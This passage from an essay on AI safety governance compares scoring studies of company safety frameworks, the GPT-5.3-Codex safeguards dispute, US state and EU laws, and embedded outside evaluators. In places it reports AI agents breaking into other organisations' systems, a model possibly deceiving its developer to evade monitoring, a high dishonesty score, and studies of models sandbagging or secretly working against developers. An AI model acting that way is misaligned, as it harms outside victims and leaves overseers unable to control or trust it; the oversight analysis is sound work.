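| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

Anthropic's score of 34% rates the text of its May 2025 policy against a deliberately demanding standard, not how many of its promises the company keeps. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, whereas aviation has had decades to develop its safety practices.

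The gaps that all or nearly all the frameworks share are more useful than the total scores. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored 10% at most. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. This is a serious omission because a company could edit or suppress a bad report and still claim to welcome independent testing.

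G42's third place needs some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as SaferAI discloses in a footnote. G42 may therefore have had a better idea than its competitors of what the assessors would look for. The researchers published their reasons and the relevant quotations for all 780 marks, so readers can check whether the marks were too generous.

Because the criteria stay fixed, the scores can also show when a company weakens its policy. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications, and several of xAI's scores fell.

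### How the best practices add up to 54%

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion.

The table below shows how such a composite works, with three invented companies and four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Larkfield | Company B | Company C | Highest mark |
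|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 40% | 75% | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| Testing by outsiders | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Power to stop a launch | 20% | 25% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Anonymous reporting by staff | 10% | 0% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **38%** | **29.5%** | **31%** | **69%** |

The composite total comes from multiplying each highest mark by its weight:

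(0.4 × 75) + (0.3 × 50) + (0.2 × 75) + (0.1 × 90) = 69

No company in the table scores above 38%, but a company could score 69% by copying existing passages. In the real study, a composite of such passages scores 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risks. Companies can adopt board committees and risk officers from banking, but nobody yet has a good method for estimating how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe.

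The composite weakens the excuse that better frameworks are impractical, but it doesn't prove that one company could do everything on the list. The highest marks on 16 of the 65 criteria came from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues class as leading developers, and a company far from building a dangerous model can easily promise strict controls. Taking the highest of 12 marks also tends to select marks that the assessors set too generously, so the true figure may be somewhat below 54%.

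### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute leaves more to expert judgement. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks, governance and harm that AI products have already caused. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and safety benchmarks, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

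Seven experts read the evidence and gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew well. They could weight the indicators however they chose. The institute converted the letters into numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. It then averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered survey |
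|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" means preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and the graders found that even the leading companies had no credible plan for controlling such systems. The overall letter grades are less exact than the numerical scores. The index's summary table lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C, but its results text lists it as a C+.

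The survey produced details that would be hard to find in a safety framework. OpenAI said outside evaluators finished their safety tests only after its staff were already using the model widely. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body if a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind disclosed that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final tests and the release. The summary in its model card had left out these changes. Larkfield similarly trained its model for another month after red teaming, though Google's changes sound much smaller.

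These answers are unverified, but each is mildly embarrassing, so the companies had little reason to invent them. The flattering answers are more suspect. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the institute's grading sheet listed the work as in progress. The index doesn't explain the difference.

The Seoul commitments are one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. The grading sheet records whether each company signed, whether it published a framework and how far it has implemented that framework. Seven of the nine companies signed, but two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, had not published a framework. Z.ai chose the survey option for companies that had not yet published an official framework, which settles the earlier disagreement about it.

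DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments, so they cannot have broken them. Both signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024, but none of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers those. A Chinese company that kept its promises to CAICT might therefore get little credit for it.

The institute tried to treat the Chinese companies fairly. For each domain, it explained the relevant Chinese rules to the graders, including the security assessments that some AI services must pass before launch. It also told them that Chinese companies often follow official standards, and even draft rules, before anyone can enforce them. The graders could then decide how much a company's legal duties should make up for a missing public policy. They seem to have given some credit, because according to the index, the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect the Chinese regulatory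 environment. But DeepSeek, which works under the same national rules, got an F for safety frameworks, while the other two got a D-.

### Why the three scores don't compare

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the company published evidence that it kept its White House promises? | How complete and firm is its safety framework? | How responsible are its policies and conduct overall? |
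| Evidence | Company documents up to the end of 2024 | The framework alone | Documents, news, benchmarks and a survey up to June 2026 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |

The scores in a row of this table aren't comparable. The difference between OpenAI's 83% and 33% comes from the criteria, not from a decline in its performance. Under the White House rubric, a company earns a full point for showing that outsiders tested a model, while SaferAI's criteria cover who chose the testers, whether they could repeat the company's tests and who would see the results. Converting the institute's grades into percentages wouldn't make them comparable either, since a C reflects the opinions of several experts and doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points.

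Even the order of the companies changes between rankings. Meta is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study and well behind it in the institute's index. Stelling and colleagues noticed similar differences from other rankings and attributed them to their own study's narrow focus. Meta's framework described specific ways an attack might unfold, while Google's relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The institute also counted Meta's record on child safety and its treatment of employees who speak out.

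A score is most useful when compared with others from the same study. Readers can reasonably conclude from Wang and colleagues' scores that Microsoft had published more evidence about its White House promises than Apple had. But a score of 80% in any of the three studies would not mean that a company is 80% safe.

### Silence, good writing and the choice of weights

Companies can fairly object when an assessor counts a lack of published evidence as failure. A developer may protect its model weights very well but say little about how, because a detailed description would help thieves. Wang and colleagues admit that companies may keep promises without publishing evidence, and that only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. But at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something without endangering themselves.

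Assessors could deal with this by separating promises that were broken from those they can't check. Suppose Larkfield has published good evidence that it met 18 of 30 indicators, an assessor has evidence that it failed 4, and nobody outside the company knows about the other 8. A yes-or-no rubric would give it 18/30, or 60%. A range from 60% to 87% (26/30) would be more accurate because it allows for the 8 unknowns, and it would narrow if Larkfield published more. Readers could also tell from a wide range that a company had disclosed little.

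A rubric can also give companies points for doing nothing. The White House promise on watermarks covers audio and images, and eight of the 16 companies didn't make models that produce either. Each of the eight still received all four points, worth 13% of the total. Apple's total for all eight promises was four points. Leaving out indicators that don't apply to a company would be fairer than giving full marks, and would make the average watermarking score much lower.

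Scoring companies on their documents also rewards good writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong practices but a vague framework could score below one with weak practices and a well-written framework. They cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for publishing them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

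The Future of Life Institute partly avoids this problem by grading a company's whistleblowing policy separately from its record. Meta's policy earned reasonable marks, but the graders marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. This approach needs evidence from outside the company, which is easier to find for companies that journalists and former employees talk about. The graders had little such evidence for DeepSeek and Z.ai, and they disagreed about whether the lack of reported retaliation should count in those companies' favour.

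The weights are another weak point because they can decide who comes first. In the White House study, Google beats Microsoft by 77% to 73% when every indicator counts equally. When every promise counts equally, Microsoft leads by 74% to 72%. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's study depends on its score for governance. Without that group of criteria, OpenAI would lead:

OpenAI: (32 + 28 + 38) ÷ 3 ≈ 33%

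Anthropic: (26 + 21 + 41) ÷ 3 ≈ 29%

OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three groups sharing the rest equally.

These calculations are possible because both studies published their component scores. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and sets no fixed weights, so readers can't tell whether seven experts broadly agreed that OpenAI deserved a C or some gave it a B and others a D. Publishing the spread of grades without the graders' names would show how much they agreed.

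Changing the weights has much less effect on large gaps. Cohere scores 12% or less in all four of SaferAI's groups, so no weighting of those groups could raise its overall score above 12%.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

None of the three studies would easily show whether a company followed its own framework on a particular day. This can be hard to determine even when the rule and the release are both public, as a dispute about OpenAI illustrates.

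OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. Its system card, a safety report, described it as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but chose the classification as a precaution.

The dispute is about which safeguards this classification required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special protections for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these protections in place before the release. It claimed that this broke SB 53, a new California law which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

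The main evidence comes from OpenAI's own report. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, Gallagher cites page 29, where OpenAI acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. This acknowledgment is hard to reconcile with the confident sentence in the report's introduction.

OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. The company called the wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified its intent. Fortune reported that, in OpenAI's view, the extra protections apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model's ability to pursue a long task without human help.

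OpenAI's reading has a sensible basis, because a model that can break into computers is a greater danger to its own developer if it can also carry out a long plan. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The precautionary classification also counts in the company's favour, since it could have avoided the question by waiting for firmer evidence.

But OpenAI's defence has a serious weakness. Gallagher reports that the company says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If the protections depend on an ability that OpenAI can't measure well, it can't be confident that a model doesn't need them. It would have been more cautious for OpenAI to apply them anyway, just as it had applied the High classification without definitive evidence. The timing is also awkward, because OpenAI published its clarification in the same report that announced the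 model.

Gallagher says that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. I find The Midas Project's case stronger on the published evidence, but the dispute is about interpretation, and no independent body could settle it before the release. An assessor with a single indicator for "applied the required safeguards" would have to give OpenAI a 1 under OpenAI's reading and a 0 under The Midas Project's.

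A numerical rule leaves less room for this kind of argument. In August 2025 xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Because the score was clearly over the limit, xAI had to defend an exception, which readers could judge for themselves.

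Outsiders can only partly check Google's promise to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that its existing ones applied, then that it had carried out more. The increase looks material by any ordinary standard, but an outsider can't tell whether the extra evaluations were adequate without seeing them.

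The incident reports of 2026 showed how safeguards performed against capable models, which policy documents had not. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, in some cases during tests. A framework can describe the barriers around such a model, but it can't show that they will hold. After the OpenAI incident, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. Scores based on promises about public releases would miss this danger, because a company could earn every red-teaming point in the White House study while an unreleased model was attacking someone else's computers.

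## From voluntary reports to legal duties and outside audits

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not just a promise, because California now fines large developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. All of these build on documents that companies first published voluntarily. California's legislature wrote in its law that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (AGORA's copy of *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's lawmakers repeated this finding almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

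### One duty in Europe and three states

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

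The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. The company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. Under the White House commitments, companies had promised much of this without a deadline or a penalty.

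Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are useful because the public scores of companies' promises contain little information about unreleased models. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymized incident totals each year.

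New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar to California's law. One small difference is that a framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office must also agree to the schedule for summaries of internal risks, whereas a Californian developer can set its own reasonable schedule. The department has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may be able to specify how much detail a framework needs.

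The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means. Signatories give their frameworks and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risks.

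| | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit 2028 |
| Who sees the framework | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Main confidential material | Full frameworks and model reports | Incident reports; summaries of internal risks | Same as California | Same, plus the unredacted audit report |
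| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside check | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Company describes its own use of outsiders | Company describes its own use of outsiders | Annual audit |

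For a large company, the maximum fine is much higher in Europe than in California. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, had revenue of $10 billion, California could fine it at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.01% of its revenue. The European maximum would be $300 million. Losing customers over a bad report could cost Larkfield more than the fine, but it already faced that risk when reporting was voluntary.

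In California, a company can face a fine for a missing report, a misleading one or a failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring the case. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Larkfield claimed to have "addressed" the problems its red team found, when 15 remained open. That claim would be illegal only if it was materially misleading about catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework, and if Larkfield had no reasonable basis for it. To bring a case, the attorney general would also have to learn that the 15 problems remained open.

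### Where the European code found its precedents

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues looked for company precedents for the 16 safety and security commitments in the code's third draft. They searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, and found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the measures.

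This is good evidence that the drafters mostly didn't invent requirements from nothing, and it makes it harder for a company to argue that a measure is impossible. But five companies out of more than a dozen show that there is a precedent, rather than a consensus. A relevant quotation can also be much weaker than the measure beside it. For example, a policy saying that a company may consult outsiders doesn't meet a requirement for outside testing. The researchers caution that their mapping doesn't indicate legal compliance.

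The draft code went beyond common practice by calling for independent assessments before the release of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. SaferAI found that no company had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. Companies also couldn't rewrite the code's requirements themselves, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own policy when a requirement becomes inconvenient.

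The Commission published the final code in July 2025, with the 16 commitments condensed into ten. The code kept the main parts: a framework, a report on each model, security measures, incident reports and outside evaluators. A company can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible when there are few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help increase their number.

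### What lawmakers removed

The American laws became weaker on their way to adoption. The California Legislature's SB 1047, a bill from 2024, would have required an outside auditor's report and let the attorney general see it without redactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, its successor, has no audit, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists further cuts made before it passed:

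- the highest fine fell from $10 million to $1 million;
- the ban on misleading statements gained its good-faith exemption;
- some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm;
- risk assessments of internal models became confidential summaries.

The change to incidents matters because, under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no sign that anyone was physically hurt. The breach could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This would be difficult to prove. The law may therefore not have covered one of the most alarming incidents of 2026, even though lawmakers wrote it with this kind of danger in mind.

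New York made similar concessions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been: a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones $3 million instead of $30 million. The final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

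These cuts made the laws easier for companies to accept. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. Shared definitions save companies work and make their reports easier to compare. But if the states keep copying one another, they will also copy the narrow definition of an incident, as Illinois already has.

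### How the Illinois audit will work

Illinois's SB 315 includes the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

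The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, which differs from a duty to disclose.

**Access.** A company chooses what outsiders read in its disclosures. But an Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. At Larkfield, she could ask for the red team's full list of 60 problems. The company may make her read it on its premises and restrict her notes, which protects secrets but could slow a complicated audit.

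To keep the audit independent, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

Under the act, a developer that skips the audit can be fined. The lead auditor has to sign the report and certify its results, but the act sets no penalty for an auditor who approves a bad report. Laws on fraud or negligence might still apply. An early version of a California bill, AB 1405, would have let AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct, according to LegiPlex.

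The report must explain whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The Illinois act limits the audit to one section, which covers frameworks, launch reports and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor could approve a company that had hidden an incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's compliance with the act's obligations. The act doesn't define "internal controls", and it requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, although few such standards exist for AI safety.

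By default, the act gives the attorney general only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, while SB 1047 would have provided the full report on request. Redacting the attorney general's copy seems like a mistake. A company has good reasons to hide details of its security from the public, but much weaker reasons to hide them from the official who has to decide whether it broke the law.

This kind of audit also measures a company against its own framework. If the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor may have to report that the company complied.

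### The White House accord as a voluntary audit

The September 2026 accord sets a December deadline for hiring auditors, so it could produce outside audits more than a year before Illinois requires them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the accord as calling for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so companies could hire either. An auditor usually checks whether a company follows a standard, while an evaluator may only test how a model behaves, and could do this well without learning who approved its release.

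The accord's auditors report to a board committee, while a company in Illinois must publish at least a redacted version of its audit. It is unclear how many of the accord's six signatories have hired an auditor. Still, early audits could show what access an auditor needs and how long the work takes, which Illinois could use in 2028.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in the same month. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". Evaluators who work inside a company can read internal records and follow a model through training, instead of testing it for a few days before release.

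Anthropic carried out a large part of its pledge within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had desks, company computers and about the same access as its own risk teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the negotiations appear to have improved the terms.

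Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers:

1. narrow investigations, which evaluators need approval to publish;
2. more information, with freedom to publish subject to redactions that evaluators can challenge;
3. employee-like access with similar publication rights, which only METR had in October.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and was reviewing the weapons chapter of the August report.

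OpenAI did not take the equivalent step until 16 November, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

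Apollo's terms are the most detailed, which makes them the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
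| Limits on access | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Selected material; OpenAI can withhold more for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Right to object | Can publicly dispute redactions | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

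OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is a useful protection, although readers would know only that something was missing.

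Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

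The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI described METR's assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the quoted description comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

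Access to employees became a more delicate subject in October, when OpenAI dismissed three staff for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator. SB 53 may not protect them if they do, because its new whistleblower section covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention outside evaluators. The equivalent section of the Illinois law doesn't mention the auditor either.

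Financial ties between evaluators and developers are another problem. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for its work. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois bans a "financial interest" between developer and auditor, but it is unclear whether this kind of commercial partnership would count.

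Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. By December 2026, METR was working inside Anthropic, while OpenAI had signed agreements but the main reports from them were still to come. Apollo's four months would run into 2027.

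### Stronger reports or weaker promises

Legal duties can strengthen voluntary reporting by reaching companies that would rather not report. Meta and xAI had not answered the OECD's questionnaire by late 2025, but they can't opt out of SB 53 if they meet its size thresholds, as both very probably do. The law also gives outside critics such as The Midas Project more influence, because they can point to possible violations that the attorney general can pursue.

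Some evidence suggests that regulation leads companies to publish more. For example, OpenAI's policy on harmful manipulation is in the document it wrote to meet its regulatory obligations. Without those obligations, OpenAI might have published nothing on the subject.

The opposing argument is that a company will promise less if it can be fined for breaking its promises. SB 53 requires Larkfield to describe its approach to outside testing but not to use outside testers. Larkfield could cover the subject by writing that it "will delay every release until outside testers have finished", or that it "may consult outside testers where appropriate". A cautious lawyer would recommend the second sentence because it would be almost impossible to break, while the first could lead to a fine whenever a launch is rushed.

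Anthropic's rewrite of its policy fits this argument, since it came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect and combined weaker promises with fuller reporting. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and there is no direct evidence that fear of a fine influenced it. xAI weakened its promise of outside testing a month before SB 53 became law, which shows that companies can weaken their promises without the threat of a fine, though the threat could make them do it more often.

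A law can reduce this incentive by setting minimum requirements that apply regardless of what a company writes in its framework. The EU code partly does this because it sets out the measures itself. New York's regulator could try to do the same through its rules. In California, much will depend on how courts read vague frameworks. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether the case relies on SB 53. If it does, it could show whether promising very little protects a company.
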